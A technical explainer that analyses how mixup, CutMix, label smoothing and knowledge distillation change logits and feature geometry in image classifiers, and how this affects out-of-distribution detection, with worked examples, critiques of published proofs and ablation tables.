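When mixup blends a cat image and a dog image equally, the label is 0.5 for each of those classes and 0 for the other 998. The loss is lowest when the cat and dog logits are equal, since ln(0.5/0.5) is zero, and as far above the rest as possible. Mixup therefore stops either class from dominating the blend, but it sets no finite gap between those two classes and the others. Adding label smoothing of 0.1 makes that gap finite. The targets become 0.4501 for cat and dog and 0.0001 for each other class, so the best gap is ln(0.4501/0.0001), or about 8.4, compared with 9.1 for an unmixed image with the same smoothing.

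Mixup limits the logits of an ordinary photograph of a cat only indirectly, through training images that look almost like one. Suppose a blend is 95% cat and 5% another image, too faint for the network to recognise. Over many such blends, the network minimises its average loss by spreading the remaining 5% over all the classes. Its target is then the same as with label smoothing of 0.05, and it will probably produce similar outputs for an unmixed cat.

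Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved an exact version of this. They showed that the mixup loss equals an ordinary loss on modified training data, in which every image and every label has moved some way towards the average of the whole training set, with random perturbations added on top. The modified label is

ỹ = ȳ + θ̄(y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the average label and θ̄ is the mean share of the larger image in a blend. If all classes are equally common, ȳ gives each of them 1/K, so the formula is label smoothing with β = 1 − θ̄. This works out at a β of 0.10 for mixup with α = 0.2, 0.25 with α = 1 and 0.41 with α = 10. On average, then, torchvision's mixup setting softens labels by about as much as its label smoothing does.

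The random perturbations make mixup different from label smoothing. Label smoothing softens every image's label by the same amount, while mixup softens the label more when the image is more visibly blended. A network that can detect how strongly an image is blended can therefore stay confident about clean photographs. At α = 0.2, it trains on many nearly clean images, because one image makes up at least 99% of the blend in about four draws out of ten.

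### One step of gradient descent

Xiong and colleagues approach the largest logit from a different direction, by asking how it changes in a single training step. Their Proposition 4.1 compares a step of gradient descent on the ordinary loss L with a step on L_aug, the loss with either label smoothing or mixup. If i* is the class with the largest logit and Δv[i*] is the change in that logit, they claim that

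Δv[i*] − Δv_aug[i*] ∝ (∂L_aug/∂v − ∂L/∂v)[i*] ≥ 0

So the largest logit rises less, or falls more, in the step with soft labels.

The first half of the proof relates the change in the logit v[i*] to its gradient. A training step alters W, b and the feature extractor G, all of which affect v[i*]. Xiong and colleagues add up these effects and drop those that come from the gradients of the other logits, which tend to be much smaller. The resulting change is proportional to −∂L/∂v[i*]. This approximation is fair when the network spreads its remaining probability over many classes, but poor when one other class has most of it.

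With ordinary labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit j is p_j − y_j. Label smoothing replaces y_j with y_smooth,j, which raises the gradient for the correct class by β(1 − 1/K) and so pushes that class's logit down. On ImageNet with β = 0.1, the increase is 0.0999, whatever the network's current output. This lowers the largest logit only if that logit belongs to the correct class. If the network misclassifies the image, smoothing changes the largest logit's gradient by −β/K, or −0.0001, which pushes that logit very slightly up.

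The proof for mixup is much weaker. It starts from an approximation that Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, derived by expanding the mixup loss in a Taylor series and keeping the first-order term:

L_mix ≈ L + (y − p)ᵀv

Zou and colleagues obtain this form only for training images that average to zero and a network that behaves linearly around each image. Their version also multiplies the added term by the expected share of the second image, which is 0.14 at α = 0.2 under the distribution they use. Xiong and colleagues leave this factor out, which exaggerates the effect about sevenfold but can't change its direction.

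The direction is where the proof fails. For it to work, the following sum must never be negative:

Σ_(k≠i*) p_k (1 + p_i* log(p_k / p_i*))

With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × ln(1/9)), or about −0.10. With 1,000 classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, it turns negative once the correct class's probability exceeds roughly 0.18, and at 0.9 it is −0.72. The class i* has the largest logit by definition, so no other class can have a higher probability. Xiong and colleagues' first argument for the inequality, that the terms are positive wherever p_k ≥ p_i*, therefore doesn't support it. Their second argument, that the terms are close to zero for confident correct predictions, conflicts with the value of −0.72. Zou and colleagues had warned that the first-order term can be negative for some images early in training.

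Proposition 4.1 is therefore sound for label smoothing on correctly classified images and unproven for mixup in most cases. Even where it holds, it covers only one step from a shared set of weights. The two networks differ after that step, and the proposition doesn't predict their logits after 100 epochs. For label smoothing, the best gap of 9.1 is a better guide to those later logits.

The stronger evidence for mixup comes from Xiong and colleagues, who compared the largest logits of networks trained on ImageNet-200 with different techniques. Label smoothing and mixup both clearly lowered the largest logits, whereas random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed them. The logits also fell proportionally more for ID images than for OOD images.

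### When a lower logit harms detection

That last observation matters more than the fall itself. Equal proportional falls leave the AUROC unchanged, but detection gets worse if ID images lose a larger proportion of their score than OOD images do. Here is an invented example with one image of each kind:

| | Largest logit, ID image | Largest logit, OOD image | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13 | 12 | ID |
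| Both fall by 40% | 7.8 | 7.2 | ID |
| ID falls by 40%, OOD by 30% | 7.8 | 8.4 | OOD |

Proposition 4.2 of Xiong and colleagues generalises the last row. Let s_i and s_o be the largest logits of a random ID image and a random OOD image under the original recipe. The new recipe lowers them by the proportions r_i and r_o. If s_i is never negative and 1 > r_i > r_o, the AUROC stays the same or falls. Any drop in AUROC grows with (r_i − r_o)/(1 − r_o).

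When r_i is the same for all ID images and r_o is the same for all OOD images, a pair changes order exactly when the OOD score was below the ID score but above (1 − r_i)/(1 − r_o) times it. If ID scores fall by 40% and OOD scores by 30%, that factor is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. An OOD score of 12 is 0.92 times an ID score of 13, so the order flips. An OOD score of 11 is only 0.85 times as large, so it stays lower, at 7.7 against 7.8. No pair can flip the other way, so the loss in AUROC is the share of all pairs that lie within this narrow band. Pairs that the detector already separates well keep their order.

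The condition that s_i is never negative is harmless in practice, and Xiong and colleagues confirm that it holds for ImageNet-200. The assumption that the falls are constant is less safe. Their supplement extends the proof to falls that vary from image to image, but only if the smallest fall of any ID image exceeds the largest fall of any OOD image. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition, and a larger average fall for ID images doesn't guarantee a lower AUROC. Suppose two ID images with scores of 20 and 13 fall by 50% and 20%, to 10 and 10.4, while an OOD image falls by 25%, from 12 to 9. The ID images fall more on average (35% against 25%), yet both still score above the OOD image. The measured falls fit the explanation but don't by themselves establish that AUROC must drop, so AUROC has to be measured directly.

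### Why ID images might lose more

Neither proposition explains why ID logits fall further than OOD logits. *Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial answer. In selective classification, a network declines to answer when its prediction is probably wrong. All the images belong to known classes, and the task is to separate correct predictions from errors. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing makes networks worse at this across a range of tasks and architectures.

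Their explanation rests on the same gradient difference as the label-smoothing half of Proposition 4.1, but they also consider what happens when the network is wrong. Smoothing pushes the largest logit down with a strength of β − β/K if it belongs to the correct class, and pushes it up with a strength of β/K if it doesn't. Now consider a kind of image that the network classifies correctly with probability q. The average downward push is

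β(q − 1/K)

With β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the reduction is 0.095 for images that the network gets right 95% of the time and 0.040 for images that it gets right 40% of the time. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where high confidence is justified and leaves it relatively high on doubtful predictions. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes overconfidence on misclassified images as a known defect of label smoothing.

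OOD images cannot simply be treated as images with a very low q, because they take no part in training and so no gradient acts on their logits directly. Training changes their scores only through the weights they share with ID images. An OOD image that activates the same features as a doubtful ID image may well keep more of its score, which would produce the pattern that Xiong and colleagues measured. Xia and colleagues leave OOD detection to future work, so this step remains a conjecture.

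There is also some reason to doubt that selective classification and OOD detection improve or worsen together. Xiong and colleagues cite *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which found that methods with good OOD detection can be poor at catching misclassified ID images. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar result for GRAM, which detects OOD images well but doesn't separate right from wrong predictions at all. A training method that harms selective classification may therefore also harm OOD detection, but the effect on OOD detection has to be measured separately.

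### One ingredient at a time

Xiong and colleagues ran an ablation, adding training ingredients separately to measure how each one affects OOD detection. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200 for 100 epochs each, using the simple v1 recipe plus one ingredient, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The figures below are for MLS, and the last row combines label smoothing with both kinds of mixing.

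| Added to the v1 recipe | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Mean | Change in mean | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.90 | 91.11 | 87.01 | | 86.37 |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 80.74 | 87.25 | 84.00 | −3.01 | 86.87 |
| Plain mixup, α = 0.2 | 82.47 | 90.49 | 86.48 | −0.53 | 87.11 |
| CutMix, α = 1 | 78.65 | 86.25 | 82.45 | −4.56 | 86.30 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 81.48 | 88.70 | 85.09 | −1.92 | 86.86 |
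| Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 79.85 | 86.75 | 83.30 | −3.71 | 86.92 |

Training with the full v2 recipe for the same 100 epochs gives a mean AUROC of 82.78, 4.2 points below the baseline. Label smoothing and the two kinds of mixing together account for 3.7 of those points, so they are probably the main cause. Their separate losses add up to 4.9 points, so their effects partly overlap. The loss depends on how the detector scores images, since KNN's AUROC falls by at most about 1.4 points in any of these networks.

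Xiong and colleagues conclude in their main text that "mixup" greatly reduces detection performance, but they mean mixup combined with CutMix, which hides a large difference between the two. Plain mixup at torchvision's setting lowers detection performance by only half a point and produces the most accurate network in the table. CutMix lowers it by 4.6 points and doesn't improve accuracy in this experiment. Someone who read only the main text might remove mixup from a recipe and keep CutMix, which is the more harmful of the two.

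Even the half-point drop for plain mixup is doubtful. The table's baseline is a set of networks that Zhang and colleagues published with OpenOOD v1.5. Xiong and colleagues also trained their own baseline with the same recipe, and its mean AUROC is 86.64. Relative to that second baseline, plain mixup lowers AUROC by 0.16 points, label smoothing by 2.6 and CutMix by 4.2. The two baselines differ by 0.37 points despite sharing a recipe, and the published averages don't include the spread between seeds. A drop of 0.16 or even 0.53 points could easily be chance, but the difference between baselines is much too small to explain the drops for label smoothing and CutMix.

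#### Stronger mixing

The greater harm from CutMix might come from its stronger default mixing. Xiong and colleagues also trained both methods at the same three values of α:

| α | Mixup: mean AUROC | Mixup: accuracy (%) | CutMix: mean AUROC | CutMix: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48 | 87.11 | 83.93 | 86.68 |
| 1 | 84.70 | 86.27 | 82.45 | 86.30 |
| 10 | 81.82 | 82.04 | 81.58 | 85.89 |

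Stronger mixing makes detection worse for both plain mixup and CutMix. CutMix is more harmful at equal strength, by about 2.5 points at α = 0.2 and 2.3 at α = 1. The two come close only at α = 10, where plain mixup has also lost more than four points of accuracy, so its low AUROC may partly reflect a worse classifier.

Xiong and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because a network can easily tell a mixup image, which looks like a double exposure, from a clean photograph, and so learns to lower its confidence mainly for blends. CutMix images are made of pieces of real photographs. When one shows an ordinary cat's face with a patch of something else in the corner, the network still has to give "cat" less than full probability, and it may then do the same for clean photographs of cats. Testing this would require the largest logits of clean images from networks trained with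 each method separately, but the published measurements combine the two.

#### Stronger smoothing

The results for label smoothing are less orderly. For ImageNet-200, with 200 classes, the best gap follows from the same formula as before:

| β | Best gap | Mean AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 87.01 | 86.37 |
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 84.00 | 86.87 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 84.54 | 86.45 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 84.72 | 86.51 |
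| 0.95 | 2.4 | 81.30 | 75.30 |

Xiong and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that more smoothing causes a larger loss in AUROC, at least over the range that anyone would use. AUROC drops by 3 points between β = 0 and β = 0.1, then rises by 0.7 points up to β = 0.5, although the limit on the logit gap keeps falling. It drops again at β = 0.95, but by then accuracy has fallen by 11 points, and the target for the correct class is only about 0.055. The 0.7-point rise may be noise, but the size of the largest logit clearly doesn't determine the AUROC, as expected if the harm comes from unequal falls in the logit.

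The average softness of the labels is not enough to predict how much AUROC falls. Mixup with α = 0.2 softens the average label by 0.10, the same as the usual label smoothing, but lowers AUROC by about 0.5 points, compared with 3 for smoothing. At α = 1, mixup softens the average label by 0.25, and its AUROC of 84.70 is nearly the same as the 84.54 for label smoothing of 0.25.

#### Smaller datasets and some misplaced rows

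Some published tables contain copying errors that affect these comparisons. In the main text of Xiong and colleagues' paper, the table comparing ways of repairing mixup on ImageNet-200 lists mixup with an AUROC of 84.00 and an accuracy of 86.87%, which are the figures for label smoothing. The full ablation in the supplement gives 85.09 and 86.86% for mixup combined with CutMix, as in the table above, so the main text overstates the harm from mixing by about one point of AUROC.

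In the supplement, the CIFAR-10 results for label smoothing and for mixup with CutMix are swapped between two tables. The ablation reports a mean AUROC of 84.09 for label smoothing and 86.64 for mixup with CutMix, against a baseline of 89.31. The table for AugDelete, a repair that retrains only the last layer, reverses the two results. The ablation is probably right, because a separate table on repairing mixup matches it. If so, label smoothing lowers mean AUROC by 5.2 points and mixing lowers it by 2.7. Label smoothing also raises the near-OOD FPR@95 from 61% to 94%, which makes MLS almost useless at that threshold.

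On CIFAR-100 the order reverses. Label smoothing lowers the mean AUROC by only 1.0 point, from 80.36 to 79.40, while mixup with CutMix lowers it by 5.2, to 75.13. All the CIFAR networks are also ResNet-18s, so which method does more harm depends on the dataset even when the architecture is the same.

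## What mixup does to the separation of features

Mixup and CutMix harm MLS partly by limiting the gaps between logits. Training on mixed images also changes the features, and any harm to the KNN score must come from this change because the score uses no logits. Published results conflict on whether the change in features helps detection, and some of the confusion arises because "separation" can refer to three different distances.

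### Three distances in feature space

- Separation between ID classes is the distance from one class's centre to another's.
- Spread within a class is the typical distance of its images from their own centre.
- Separation of ID from OOD is the distance from an OOD image's features to the nearest region that ID images occupy.

Accuracy depends on the distance between classes and the spread within them. Detection also depends on where the network places images from outside those classes in feature space, which the training loss doesn't directly control.

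Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs has a feature vector with two entries. The first distinguishes cats from dogs. The second measures how bushy the tail is, which distinguishes foxes from dogs but not cats from dogs. Cats centre on (−3, 0) and dogs on (3, 0), and a fox, which is OOD here, lands at (3, 3). A new training recipe moves the cats to (−5, 0) and the dogs to (5, 0), tightens both classes, and shrinks the tail entry almost to zero, so the fox lands at (5, 0.4).

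| Distance | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cat centre to dog centre | 6 | 10 |
| Typical dog to dog centre | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fox to dog centre | 3 | 0.4 |

The new network is the better classifier, but the fox is now closer to the dog centre than a typical dog is. A detector based on that distance would accept the fox as ID. Testing on cats and dogs alone would not reveal this, because both distances that involve only ID images have improved.

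Shrinking the whole feature space, by contrast, does no harm. If every feature vector becomes half as long, all distances halve, and the KNN score ranks the images in the same order.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is an extreme form of the tightening in this example. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, after observing what happens to features when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training set. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, lists four properties:

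1. The spread within each class shrinks towards zero, so all training images of a class end up at nearly the same point.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(K − 1).
3. Each class's row in the last-layer matrix W points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

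With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two of them, measured from the centre, is 120°. With ten classes the angle is about 96°, and with 200 it is just over 90°. K class means arranged like this span only K − 1 directions, so a fully collapsed ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 would use nine directions in its 512-dimensional feature space for its training images. Real networks rarely reach full collapse, but *MahaVar* notes that the same tendencies appear well before it.

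The definition covers only training images and is compatible with both good and bad OOD detection. If the ID images sit at K tight points, an OOD image that lands anywhere else should be easy to spot. But a network that has discarded everything except class identity may be unable to place an OOD image, such as a fox, away from those points. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues, who observed that ID and OOD images are harder to separate when features are close to collapse, and that rescaling all feature vectors to the same length partly repairs this. It also describes a detector by Liu and colleagues that exploits collapse by checking how well an image's features line up with the last-layer row of the predicted class. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates the features' variation in the directions that separate classes, and that this makes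 the network miss structurally simple OOD images.

### Where mixed images land

Mixup changes this arrangement because the network must now also place images that are part cat and part dog. Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, trained wide ResNets and vision transformers with mixup at α = 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of small clothing images. They passed mixed training images through each network, picked three classes at random, and projected the features onto a plane in which those classes form a triangle.

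A blend of two images from the same class landed at that class's corner of the triangle, whatever the proportions. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the boundaries between classes. The most even blends lay nearest the middle, and the channels were denser there than near the corners. When Fisher and colleagues gave mixed images to a network trained without mixup, the region between the corners was merely noisy.

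Fisher and colleagues had expected a simpler arrangement, with a half-and-half blend halfway between two corners, and they got this when they replaced cross-entropy with a squared-error loss. To explain the difference, they analysed an idealised model in which the rows of W are already in the symmetric arrangement and training can place each feature vector anywhere, with a small penalty on its length. They proved that the best position for a same-class blend is a multiple of that class's row, regardless of the proportions, and that the best position for a cat-dog blend is a weighted sum of the cat and dog rows.

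Solving their equations for the settings they plot (ten classes, rows of length 3 and a length penalty of 0.000001) gives these positions:

| Training image | Length of feature vector | Largest logit | Distance from the cat corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cat | 4.7 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 90% cat, 10% dog | 5.6 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| 50% cat, 50% dog | 5.7 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Midpoint of the two corners, for comparison | 3.1 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

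The half-and-half blend lies almost twice as far from the origin as the midpoint does. The cat and dog logits both have to be far above the rest, and a longer feature vector achieves that.

The 90% cat is more surprising because it lies only 0.5 from the even blend but 3.9 from the pure cat. For a pure cat, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 15.7. The difference that minimizes the loss is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, for the 90% blend and zero for an even blend. Mixing in 10% dog therefore moves the features most of the way into the channel. This explains why plots of real networks have sparse regions near the corners.

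The model doesn't match real networks exactly. In some trained networks, the channels extended further than the theory predicts. Fisher and colleagues found that these longer channels barely increased the loss, and that fixing the last layer in its symmetric arrangement from the start brought the features closer to the predicted shape. The model also assumes that the network can determine the proportions of any blend, which a real network cannot do for very faint ones.

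#### What an OOD image could resemble

Fisher and colleagues tested no OOD images, so what follows is conjecture. Neither KNN nor the logit scores would distinguish an OOD image that lands at a corner from an ordinary member of that corner's class. Mixup offers no obvious protection against this.

An OOD image could also land in a channel. *BootOOD* (2025) describes near-OOD images as typically lying between classes, where ID features are rare. KNN would give an image in the middle of a channel a low score, because it compares the image with clean training images, which should sit near the corners. MSP would also be low there, at about 0.5. Mixup might then improve detection by giving in-between images a separate region.

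However, some ID images are in-between images too. A husky that looks like a wolf may land in the channel between those two classes, where it is hard to distinguish from an OOD animal that resembles both. The number of class pairs grows from 45 for CIFAR-10 to 4,950 for CIFAR-100 and 19,900 for ImageNet-200. If many ID test images land in channels, mixup could make detection worse.

*BootOOD* blends the features of images from different classes and trains the network to recognise the results as stand-ins for OOD data, whereas mixup treats blends as ID. *BootOOD* relies on the fact that averaging two collapsed class means always produces a shorter vector, but in the idealised model of mixup, blends have longer feature vectors than the pure classes. A detector that treats short feature vectors as a sign of OOD data might therefore miss an image that a mixup-trained network places in a channel.

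### Measurements on four ResNet-50s

Krumpl and colleagues measured the features of four of their 56 ResNet-50s: the baseline, the mixup network, the CutMix network and torchvision v2. They took the activations just before the last layer for ImageNet test images and computed five statistics, shown here relative to v2:

| Statistic | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 4.20 | 2.39 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
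| Participation ratio | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Share of activations near zero | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Mean length of feature vector | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of length | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

Total variance is the sum of the variances of all the features. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the features vary along. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 10 if ten directions share it equally. An activation counts as near zero if it is below 0.001.

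The feature lengths and total variance in the table fit Krumpl and colleagues' conclusion that the three newer recipes progressively compress the features and make them sparser, but not all the other measures do. Mixup barely changes the share of near-zero activations, CutMix raises it severalfold, and v2 raises it roughly a hundredfold. The participation ratio falls with mixup and CutMix but doubles with v2, so v2 spreads its features over more directions than the baseline does.

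Much of the compression is also a change of scale. If mixup only shortened every feature vector in the same proportion, from 2.91 to 2.22, total variance would fall by 42%, close to the actual 43%. With v2, shortening alone would cut the variance by 88%, but the actual cut is 76%, so the v2 features are more spread out relative to their length than the baseline's. A uniform change of scale can't affect the order of KNN scores, so the fall in variance is little reason to expect worse detection from KNN.

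Krumpl and colleagues computed all five statistics on ID images, so none of them measures the separation of ID from OOD. Total variance also mixes the distance between classes with the spread within them, so it can't show whether mixup brings a network closer to neural collapse. To compare ID with OOD images, they used the largest logit, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. FPR@95 was 30.62% for the baseline, 57.70% for mixup, 70.93% for CutMix and 77.52% for v2. The logits of the two sets therefore overlapped much more, but distances between features could still separate the sets well.

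The four networks are also public checkpoints rather than matched pairs, so the differences between the mixup network and the baseline may not all be due to mixup.

### Conflicting results on detection

Early evidence favoured mixup. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, a small dataset with ten classes. They used mixup at α = 0.4 and MSP as the detection score. The two OOD sets were ImageNet classes that the network had never seen and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training images.

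| Method | AUROC, unseen ImageNet classes | AUROC, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Dropout at test time | 78.93 | 70.57 |

Mixup improved detection by 2.7 points on real photographs and by 22.7 points on noise. Thulasidasan and colleagues took this as a sign that mixup reduces overconfidence away from the training data, but acknowledged that the test covered only two datasets and one architecture.

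The temperature scaling row is a reason for some caution about the whole table. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number after training. This leaves the order of MLS scores unchanged and usually changes the order of MSP scores only a little, so a fall of 24 points on real photographs is hard to explain. The experiment also predates the benchmarks researchers now use, and it is better evidence about MSP on a small dataset than about mixup in general.

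More recent results are mixed. In their ablation, Xiong and colleagues include KNN scores for the same ResNet-18 networks whose MLS results appear above. For the CIFAR datasets, they tested mixup and CutMix only together.

| Training data | Added to the v1 recipe | Near-OOD AUROC, KNN | Far-OOD AUROC, KNN | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | Nothing | 81.59 | 91.49 | |
| ImageNet-200 | Plain mixup, α = 0.2 | 81.39 | 90.84 | −0.4 |
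| ImageNet-200 | CutMix, α = 1 | 80.49 | 89.81 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | Mixup and CutMix | 80.98 | 90.17 | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 90.64 | 92.96 | |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup and CutMix | 91.58 | 94.33 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nothing | 80.18 | 82.40 | |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup and CutMix | 78.99 | 83.08 | −0.3 |

These changes are small, and on CIFAR-100 they may be noise. When Xiong and colleagues used MLS to score two sets of baseline networks trained with the same recipe, the sets differed by 1.1 points in far-OOD AUROC. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding difference was below 0.1 points, which makes the gain there more credible.

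Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixing harms the logits much more than the features. This is true of CutMix, which lowers logit-based MLS by 4.6 points and feature-based KNN by 1.4. Plain mixup on ImageNet-200 lowers them by nearly the same amount, 0.5 and 0.4 points, and either drop could be due to chance.

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) also reports that mixup hurts logit scores and helps distance scores, using OOD sets that include house numbers and handwritten digits. Mixup lowered AUROC by 3.61% for MSP and by 15.34% for the energy score, but raised it by 2.54% for KNN and moderately for Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by 6.38% for the paper's own detector, which maps features onto a sphere. The paper argues from these figures that mixup suits its method better than others, so an independent replication would be useful.

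### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The choice of score alone can reverse the effect of mixing. On CIFAR-10, with the same networks and the same OOD images, mixing lowers the mean AUROC of MLS by 2.7 points and raises that of KNN by 1.2. But this doesn't explain the early result, because Thulasidasan and colleagues found that MSP improved, while *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* reports that the same score got worse.

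Dataset size may matter as well. In the ablation, the change in KNN's mean AUROC goes from +1.2 with 10 classes to −0.3 with 100 and −1.0 with 200, which fits the idea that more classes mean more channels and more ambiguous ID images. But the three datasets also differ in image resolution, OOD test sets, and the number of training images per class (5,000 for CIFAR-10, 500 for CIFAR-100 and about 1,300 for ImageNet-200). A proper test would vary the number of classes within a single dataset. On STL-10, mixup may have improved MSP mainly by making the classifier more accurate, since a network with little training data overfits easily.

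MLS loses more AUROC as the mixing strength α rises, but Xiong and colleagues publish no such comparison for KNN. This makes it difficult to apply the geometry of Fisher and colleagues, which comes from networks trained at α = 1, to torchvision networks, which are trained at α = 0.2. At the lower value, far more of the training images are nearly clean photographs, which the network learns to place at the corners. Clean images seem to help. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, mixup has a mean AUROC 4.9 points below the baseline's, while RegMixup, which trains on clean images alongside the blends, is only 0.9 points below.

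CutMix is worse than plain mixup for KNN on ImageNet-200, but the two networks were also trained with different α, so the gap could come from the type of mixing, its strength, or both. With MLS, CutMix was still worse when both used the same α. Fisher and colleagues studied only plain mixup, so it is unknown whether CutMix produces the same corners and channels. CutMix images look more like real photographs than mixup images do, so their features could plausibly lie closer to those of clean images.

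The effect also depends on the OOD images, but not consistently. The early gain from mixup was eight times as large on noise as on photographs of unseen classes, so an average over the two would have greatly overstated the gain on photographs. On CIFAR-100, KNN gets worse on near-OOD images and slightly better on far-OOD ones. On ImageNet-200, it gets worse by 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 1.3 points on far-OOD ones, so the harm isn't confined to OOD images that resemble the training classes.

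## Why knowledge distillation may help detection

Galil and colleagues compared pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that, at most difficulty levels, knowledge distillation improved detection with MSP more than any other training method they examined. Label smoothing harms detection, although both methods train a network on soft labels. One possible reason for the difference is that a teacher's soft labels vary from image to image, while label smoothing treats every image of a class alike. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the evidence, partly because some widely used distilled networks take only the top predicted class from the teacher.

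### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its usual form in 2015. The teacher and the student process the same training image, which gives teacher logits u and student logits v. The loss divides both by a temperature T before applying the softmax function, and then compares the resulting probabilities:

q_j = exp(u_j/T) / Σ_i exp(u_i/T) and p_j = exp(v_j/T) / Σ_i exp(v_i/T)

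L_KD = −T² Σ_j q_j log p_j

A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher's logits are 6 for husky, 3 for wolf and 0 for teapot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%, and at T = 3 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The student then learns more from the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes. Most implementations add the distillation loss to the ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels, with weights α and 1 − α.

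The gradient with respect to one of the student's logits is

∂L_KD/∂v_j = T(p_j − q_j)

At T = 1, this gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The gradient for label smoothing has the same form, with the smoothed label in place of the teacher's probability q_j, so the two methods differ only in their targets.

At very high temperatures, the gradient approaches (v_j − u_j)/K if the teacher's and student's logits each average zero. The student then learns to copy the teacher's logits directly, including the largest one, which MLS uses as its score. A teacher trained on one-hot labels can produce very large logits on easy images, and its student can learn to do the same.

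### Two photographs of a husky

Consider two training photographs of huskies, one clear and one that could pass for a wolf. Label smoothing with β = 0.1 gives both the same target. An invented teacher gives the second a lower probability for husky and a much higher one for wolf:

| | Clear husky | Ambiguous husky |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing: husky | 0.9001 | 0.9001 |
| Label smoothing: wolf | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
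| Teacher: husky | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Teacher: wolf | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Best largest logit with label smoothing | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Best largest logit with the teacher | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The last two rows assume 1,000 classes, T = 1, an average logit of zero, and a teacher that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other 998 classes.

Suppose the student currently gives husky 0.85 and wolf 0.10 for both photographs. Label smoothing pushes the husky logit up for both, because 0.85 is below 0.9001. The teacher's target pushes the husky logit up for the clear photograph, where the gradient is 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10, and down for the ambiguous one, where the gradient is 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15. For the ambiguous photograph, the teacher's target also pushes the wolf logit up.

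One-hot labels also give both photographs the same target, but they don't limit the logit gap, so the logit for the clear husky can keep growing and become larger than the logit for the ambiguous one. Label smoothing stops this growth at the same point for every image, whereas a teacher's targets allow more growth for clear images than for ambiguous ones.

This could matter for detection if OOD images resemble ambiguous ID images. A jackal isn't an ImageNet class, and a photograph of one probably resembles the ambiguous husky more than the clear one. Suppose the network matches its targets perfectly and gives the jackal the same score as the ambiguous husky. With label smoothing, all three photographs have the same MSP, so the AUROC is 50. With the teacher's targets, the clear husky scores above the jackal and the ambiguous one ties with it, so the AUROC is 75.

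The benefit depends on the jackal's score. Distillation also lowers the score of the ambiguous husky, so if the jackal's score stays high, the detector will now rank that husky below the jackal. Adding the ordinary loss also reduces the difference between the two photographs' targets. With α = 0.5 and T = 1, the combined targets for husky are 0.975 and 0.85, which differ by 0.125 instead of 0.25.

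### What a student inherits from its teacher

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, tested both kinds of soft label in a controlled experiment. They treat label smoothing as distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every image. They also compare it to outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a network to give all classes equal probability on some OOD images. Label smoothing adds the same kind of term to the loss but applies it to ID images, so in their view it teaches the network to treat its own training images partly as outliers.

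Lee and Cheon trained WRN-40-2, a wide residual network, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Label smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. Xiong and colleagues found no such steady decline on ImageNet-200. Lee and Cheon then distilled each ordinary network into a student with the same architecture. The students' AUROCs were close to their teachers' on all the OOD sets.

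This experiment shows that soft labels needn't harm detection, but it doesn't show that distillation improves it. If a student only matches its teacher, and the teacher is an ordinary network with the same architecture, an engineer gains nothing by training the student.

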